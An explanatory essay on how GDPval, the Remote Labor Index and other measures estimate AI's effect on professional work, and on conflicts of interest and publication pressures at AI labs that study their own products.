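GDPval estimates that GPT-5 makes work 12% faster and 1.18 times cheaper if professionals try it once and do the task themselves when its output falls short. The 90-fold speedup leaves out the time spent checking and redoing work. GPT-4o slows professionals down, because checking its failures takes more time than its successes save. Trying a model once saves time only if its success rate exceeds the ratio of the time spent running it and checking its output to the time a professional needs to do the task, which is about 28% with these averages.

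Better models speed up the work less than their scores suggest. If review still took 109 minutes, a success rate of 85% would make the work about 2.3 times faster, and a model that never failed would make it about 3.6 times faster. Saving more time would require shortening or skipping the review. The speed advantage OpenAI claims has also shrunk. For GPT-5.2, it claimed more than 11 times the speed of experts at under 1% of the cost, according to a news report on Briefly.

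Using averages probably overstates the savings, since models fail more often on longer tasks. Suppose the 7-hour average comes from a 2-hour task that the model always gets right and a 12-hour task that it always gets wrong. The success rate is still 50%, but the professional now spends 1 hour on the first task and 13 on the second. The average remains 7 hours, so the model saves no time, and further attempts at the long task would waste time.

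Other assumptions understate the savings. In the formulas, the professional starts over after every failure, although much of GPT-5's work that lost to the professional's was usable. The formulas also include the time to review a model's work but not the time many employers would spend reviewing a colleague's.

Neither formula includes the cost of rare, serious errors, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. With one attempt, GPT-5 saved about $55 per task. If 3% of its losing deliverables were catastrophic, they would make up just under 2% of everything it produced. If reviewers missed a tenth of those, an average loss of $30,000 from each would cancel the saving. A wrong diagnosis or a badly drafted contract could easily cost more.

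### What the test leaves out

GDPval's briefs are unusually complete. In one task, for example, a band's technician would normally have to find out which musicians want to hear which others, but the brief includes this information. To test how much this helps, Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, removing details such as where to find data in the files or how to approach the problem. GPT-5 did worse on the shorter prompts, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

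Models in GDPval also get no feedback and submit their work only once, whereas a lawyer may revise a document several times after talking to the client, or discover that the client needs something else. Most of the tasks are short, with three-quarters of the public ones taking a professional 10 hours or less. Even the longest, at 100 hours, is a single assignment with fixed instructions. The test excludes physical work, confidential personal data, companies' own software and tasks that depend on talking to other people.

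Brand and Burnham add that the models receive only the files they need, while an office worker has to find them among many others. They also found that over half the tasks rely on web research, which makes the test less reliable as time passes. About 5% of tasks are written as if from an earlier date. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025 as though that period were still to come, but a model can now look up what happened.

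### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index, a test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI, gives a very different impression of what AI can do. It uses 240 projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete, including product animations, interior designs and musical arrangements. The projects took the freelancers 29 hours on average. The main measure is the automation rate, which the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* defines as the share of projects where human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the freelancer's.

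When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% and GPT-5 1.7%, according to UNU's *Beyond the Hype*. By July 2026 the top score was 16.1%, according to Import AI (2026), a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Claude Fable 5 achieved that score, and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* puts GPT-5.5 at 6.3%.

GPT-5.5 had scored 84.9% on GDPval, although both GDPval and the Remote Labor Index measure whether work is at least as good as a professional's. The gap is partly due to the Remote Labor Index's longer projects and partly to the type of work. It includes only projects that judges can evaluate by looking or listening, so it has far more design and video than ordinary office work, and models are weaker at design and video. The first agents tested also had a one-hour limit and little of the software they needed. Brand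 and Burnham point out that the index's projects, like GDPval's tasks, come with clear briefs and allow no discussion with the client. So neither a low score on the index nor a high score on GDPval shows whether accountants will keep their jobs.

### From scores to jobs

OpenAI did not present GDPval as a forecast of job displacement. In the revised paper, Patwardhan and colleagues warn against using it to make "premature claims about job replacement" or hiring and firing decisions. In its announcement, OpenAI said AI would probably change the job market, but most jobs involve more than tasks someone can write down. OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, told TechCrunch that workers could hand some tasks to a model and "do potentially higher value things". GDPval can't confirm this because it has no data on what workers or their employers do with the time saved.

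An outside test at MIT covers far more tasks than GDPval. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers on more than 6,000 tasks based on O\*NET. They found AI was improving gradually across many kinds of work, with little sign of sudden jumps in a few. Gradual improvement would give workers and employers some warning, but the test included only text tasks that a language model could attempt.

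Brand and Burnham conclude that even very high scores on GDPval would not mean that AI could do whole jobs. They expect professionals to spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it, as programmers already do. This could still reduce employment if demand for the professionals' work does not grow. With the time saved in the 7-hour example, nine people could do the work of fourteen.

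## Conflicts of interest and outside checks

OpenAI and Anthropic sell the models whose effects on work they study, so their economists' findings can help or hurt the business. A company can gain from its research without falsifying anything, by steering staff towards convenient questions, holding back a finished result, framing a published one favourably, or withholding the data that outsiders would need to check it. Outsiders can check for favourable framing by comparing a paper with the announcement that promotes it, but they rarely learn that a company has shelved a study.

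OpenAI's descriptions of its own work show how a company can frame research favorably. OpenAI's *The “How” and “Why”*, a post about how its economics team picks topics, lists among the team's beliefs that AI already does economically valuable work as well as trained professionals, or better. GDPval supports that only for self-contained assignments with unusually complete briefs. When OpenAI announced its first productivity note, it highlighted time saved, including nearly six hours a week for teachers and 95 minutes a day for state workers in Pennsylvania. Saving time helps a teacher with too much marking, but an agency that bills by the hour may respond to the same saving by cutting staff.

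The labs' control of data is harder to get around. Only OpenAI and Anthropic hold the full records of what people ask ChatGPT and Claude. Anthropic decides how to sort the conversations and which totals to release. It keeps the transcripts private, so outsiders can't check the sorting.

### Why the bias could go either way

A forecast of mass job losses can help an AI company sell its product. If AI could do the work of half a law firm's junior staff, the firm would pay a great deal for it, and investors would value the seller accordingly. A forecast of small effects can also help the company, because it calms voters, regulators and customers whose employees are worried. Investors might like either forecast, and Anthropic has had more investors to please since it began going public in November 2026 (Lichtenberg 2026, *The AI boom hits its ‘final stages’ as Anthropic goes public*).

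OpenAI and Anthropic have leaned in opposite directions on how AI will affect jobs. *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (Axios, 2026) describes rival camps, one warning that AI will gut white-collar work and the other promising that AI will greatly boost it. *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies ‘need to do a much better job’* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the policy chief, Chris Lehane, asked industry leaders to tone down their rhetoric. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of using fear to win regulation that suited it.

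Motives differ inside the companies too. A researcher who had worked at two leading labs told the journalist Jasmine Sun that some colleagues worry about job losses because they care about people, and others because unrest would be bad for business. Sun's essay on Silicon Valley's fears about jobs appeared in the New York Times in April 2026, and New Savanna's *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026) excerpts it.

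Outsiders therefore can't assume that a lab's figures are too low, as they might with a tobacco company's figures on cancer, or too high.

### Publication at OpenAI

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing economic research with unwelcome findings, such as job losses, and that at least two members of its economics team had left as a result. According to Futurism's *Closed Book*, four anonymous sources told WIRED about the departures.

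One of the two was Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025 and went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reports that, according to WIRED's sources, Cunningham's internal farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and serving as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". Other retellings are harsher, such as Futurism's paraphrase that the team was turning into a propaganda arm.

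WIRED also saw a message that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, sent to staff after Cunningham left. Kwon wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects but that, because it puts AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Staff could read this as a call to work on solutions or as a reason to keep quiet about problems. OpenAI denied suppressing research. A spokesperson said the company had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron "Ronnie" Chatterji, and that this work covers both disruption and benefits.

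Miles Brundage, OpenAI's head of policy research, made an earlier complaint publicly and under his own name when he resigned in October 2024. He wrote that the company's high profile had made it hard to publish on all the topics he cared about, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* recalls. Gizmodo also cites WIRED's account that Chatterji, who leads the company's economic research, reports to Lehane, who leads its political relations. If so, this would create an obvious pressure, though it doesn't prove that anyone acted on it.

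Brundage's complaint, Cunningham's departure and Kwon's message are well documented. The claim that OpenAI held back findings relies on unnamed sources, and neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a finished study that the company suppressed.

Sun's essay made a more specific allegation. Sun had interviewed more than 50 people, according to *notes on AI, labor, and China* in the journalist's newsletter, jasmi.news. Several of them, again anonymous, said Lehane had killed or sidelined research on five subjects. *AI Politics 13*, by Saunders, lists these as AI's environmental impact, the gender gap in ChatGPT use, the gap between cities and the countryside, how ChatGPT steers people's career decisions, and long-run economic forecasts. Lehane told Sun on the record that OpenAI wanted to do "applied physics, not theoretical physics". Saunders reads this as Lehane confirming that some work lost priority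 while presenting the choice as one of method.

Saunders concludes that OpenAI is suppressing research, but concedes that nobody outside the company knows what the studies would have found and that long-run forecasts for such a young technology may be premature. A small team also has to drop some projects. Less than six weeks after the essay appeared, OpenAI invited outside economists to study who is not benefiting from AI and how AI changes students' career preparation. Those topics overlap with two or three of the five subjects, so the company had not ruled these subjects out altogether, though any resulting papers would have to go through its review.

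### Economists on the payroll

Labs can also change what gets studied by hiring the people who would study it. Between May and July 2026, Google hired Alex Imas of the University of Chicago, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones of Stanford and Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia. All three are on leave from their universities. Tiku (2026) notes in the Washington Post article *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that all three had published research on the potential economic benefits of advanced AI. Korinek had joined Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council by November 2025, according to Frazier, Chandar and colleagues (2025) in *Scaling Laws*.

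The companies offer recruits better pay, possibly shares, a lot of computing power, and data that no university has. Molly Kinder, who studied AI and work at the Brookings Institution and now runs an organisation on the subject, expects the new recruits to push for more data to become public. But she worries that they won't be able to speak freely, which matters because few experts both know the technology this well and have the public's trust.

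Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School who has vowed never to work for a big technology company, thinks even researchers who only hope to work at Anthropic may avoid questions or recommendations that would hurt their chances of being hired. No publication rule at the company could prevent that. Casper himself would accept money from AI labs if it came through a third party, which shows how hard it is to avoid ties to the industry.

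Brad Carson, a former university president, compared the labs to Exxon, which would not let an employee write whatever they liked about climate change. He told Tiku that former academics had sent him policy papers that their new technology employers had forbidden them to publish. He would not name the firms, so nobody can check this. Carson himself chairs a super PAC (a political fundraising group) backed by Anthropic and by employees of leading AI firms.

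Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues found in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* that AI researchers who move to industry publish less and patent more. This may not apply to economists at AI labs, because the study covered people who work on AI itself. Economists at labs have little to patent, and labs hire them partly to publish.

Jack Clark, who heads Anthropic's internal think tank, defends the company's research as producing "better data for the world" even when the findings reflect badly on AI. Chatterji argues that OpenAI's quick publication helps policymakers while they can still act on the findings. These are real advantages over academic journals, which can take years to publish, but they don't give company economists the right to publish results their employer dislikes.

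The labs' research also reaches a large audience quickly. In July 2026, Google released a study concluding that AI was helping workers rather than replacing them, and major news outlets repeated the conclusion in their headlines. On the day the study came out, the Pew Research Center reported that 49% of Americans were very concerned about AI's role in the economy.

### When a lab publishes bad news

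The best-known case of a lab's research contradicting its leadership is at Anthropic. In May 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. In January 2026 he called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". By May that year he was arguing that when AI automates 90% of a job, people expand the remaining 10% and produce far more. In June, however, he warned that lasting job loss might be inherent in the technology.

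In July 2026 Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, wrote that the company's research showed no significant effect of AI on the US labour market so far. Newer data still showed no relative rise in unemployment among the workers whose tasks Claude most often automates. He also did not expect AI to make unemployment noticeably higher a year later. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (Lichtenberg, 2026) presents this as a rebuttal of Amodei, the CEO.

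The two men disagree less than the headline suggests. Amodei's forecast runs to 2030, while McCrory was describing the present and the following year, so they could both be right. Lichtenberg argues that if AI were replacing entry-level staff at the pace Amodei described, some difference in unemployment should already be visible. A large and steady loss of jobs would be visible, but a slow start might not be, because the unemployment test Anthropic published in March could miss changes smaller than about one percentage point.

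McCrory's finding was awkward for Amodei, but it didn't necessarily harm the company, because a message that AI isn't costing jobs suits a business that faces nervous regulators and is about to sell shares. Anthropic's scenarios for 2030 could also suit the company, because even those that harm knowledge workers imply an extremely capable product. The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026) reports that McCrory discussed the company's projections at Harvard in September 2026 and described his team as weighing the harm to the public from Anthropic's decisions against its commercial interests. In the most extreme case, he said, labour's share of income would fall by about 15 percentage points from its present 60%, according to Zhao's *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来”* (2026), a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

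At the same event McCrory raised the idea of taxing tokens, the units of text by which AI companies charge, and compared it to taxes on carbon and tobacco. This is better evidence of independence, since such a tax would fall directly on what Anthropic sells. Saunders gives other examples that are hard to explain as marketing. Anthropic published an experiment in which junior engineers who used its coding tool finished only slightly faster and understood their work less well afterwards. It also published a study of users who regretted letting Claude make personal decisions for them. OpenAI published the GDPval results, in which a rival's model came first.

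All of these show that a lab sometimes publishes results it would rather not have found, but they can't show how often it withholds them. Suppose a lab runs ten studies, five with good results for the lab and five with bad, and publishes all the good ones and two of the bad. Readers see the same seven studies they would see if the lab had run only those seven and published them all. Anthropic's openness also has limits. According to Saunders, an internal survey of its employees became public in April 2026 through a leak.

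### What outsiders find with the same measures

Outside economists can reduce this problem by asking their own questions, even when they depend on the labs' measures. They have reached quite different conclusions.

Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT, used the "GPTs are GPTs" scores in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) to estimate AI's effect on total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from given amounts of labour and capital. The calculation multiplies three numbers:

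*productivity gain = share of work exposed × share of that worth automating × cost saving*

Under the scores, about 20% of work counts as exposed. Acemoglu used an estimate from computer vision research that automation would pay for itself in 23% of exposed tasks within ten years. Experiments with AI tools suggested savings of around 27% of labour costs, or roughly 14.4% of all costs. Multiplying these shares gives 0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144, or about 0.66% over ten years.

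The middle number, the share of exposed tasks for which firms would find AI profitable, alone cuts the result by more than three-quarters. If that share were 100%, the same formula would give 2.9%. Exposure scores can therefore support small or large forecasts. Acemoglu's cost figures also predate today's much cheaper and more capable models, and the formula leaves out new products.

According to Zhao, McCrory calculated from the time Claude saves its users that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. Acemoglu's figure works out at less than 0.07 points a year. The two measures differ slightly, since labour productivity also rises when workers get more equipment, but that explains only part of the more than twentyfold gap. Anthropic's estimate is based on people who chose to use Claude for tasks where it helps them, whereas Acemoglu assumed that most exposed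 tasks would not be worth automating for a decade.

The clearest sign of harm to employment comes from payroll records. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. In the first version of their study, a year earlier, they reported a relative fall of 13%. For that version, they used the 2023 exposure scores and Anthropic's data on whether people use Claude to automate work or to augment it, and they found the falls mainly in jobs where people used it to automate work.

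The 19% is a gap between groups, so it doesn't mean that one in five young workers lost a job. If employment rose by 10% in the less exposed jobs and fell by 11% in the most exposed, the gap would be 19%, because 89 is 19% less than 110. The 2026 study's title begins "No Widespread Displacement".

Yale University's Budget Lab, a policy research centre, has also used both OpenAI's exposure scores and Anthropic's usage data. In October 2026 it still found no clear link between AI and changes in employment. It uses the government's monthly household survey and looks at the workforce as a whole, which explains much of why its findings differ from Stanford's. If young people in the most exposed jobs made up 2% of all workers and a fifth of those jobs disappeared, total employment would fall by only 0.4%, and by less if some of those workers found other work. SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute,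 also points out that national figures can hide pockets of disruption.

Payroll records cover many more young workers than a household survey does, so they can reveal smaller changes, but they don't show what else was happening to those workers. SIEPR puts unemployment among recent graduates at 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. But when hiring is low across the economy, people looking for a first job suffer most, whether or not AI can do the work. US hiring remained at around 50,000 a month in November 2026, according to Lichtenberg. The Stanford team tried to remove such effects by comparing more and less exposed jobs within the same firm. This accounts for a firm's overall troubles but not for a slump in particular occupations, such as programming.

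The Stanford and Yale findings are both consistent with AI having reduced hiring for some young people without yet affecting the total, but neither team is fully independent of the labs. Disagreements between newer models suggest that the scores may rank jobs wrongly. If they do, every study that uses them has the same error.

### Safeguards

Outside researchers most need better data. When the Budget Lab began tracking AI and jobs in 2025, it called for usage data from all the leading AI companies. Even that data would not answer Pamela Mishkin's objection that chat logs leave out what employers do.

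OpenAI offers researchers some access to its usage data through its Economic Research Exchange. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) set out in June, each project receives $25,000, another $7,500 a month for an assistant, and approved usage data under a non-disclosure agreement. Researchers design the study and do the analysis, but they never see conversations. They share interim findings with OpenAI's economists and must publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path". OpenAI says the review ensures accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". The first three are ordinary conditions for using private data, but OpenAI could use the last to request either an added caveat or a softer conclusion. The terms don't guarantee that researchers may publish if OpenAI objects.

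OpenAI says the first group includes well-known economists such as Anders Humlum of Chicago and Edward Miguel of Berkeley. They have reputations to protect and other sources of data, which should help them resist pressure. A doctoral student whose thesis depends on OpenAI's records would find that harder.

AI labs could adopt the disclosure rules of the American Economic Association's journals, which require authors to declare significant financial ties and to say whether an interested party had the right to review the paper before it circulated. Labs would have to do this voluntarily for most of their research, because they publish it on their own websites, where no journal can enforce the rules. Readers would then know who could have changed a paper, but not what, if anything, they changed.

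Committing in advance to publish would address the problem of studies that never appear. Saunders points to medicine, where drug companies left failed trials unpublished for decades until reforms forced them to disclose the results, and compliance is still partial. Economists have had a public registry for randomised experiments since 2013. A lab could likewise register its question, data and method before seeing any results, and set a date for publishing whatever it finds. If the date passed with no report, outsiders would know to ask for it. Registration can't help with questions that a lab never chooses to study. For those, outsiders would need access to the data on terms that let them choose the question.
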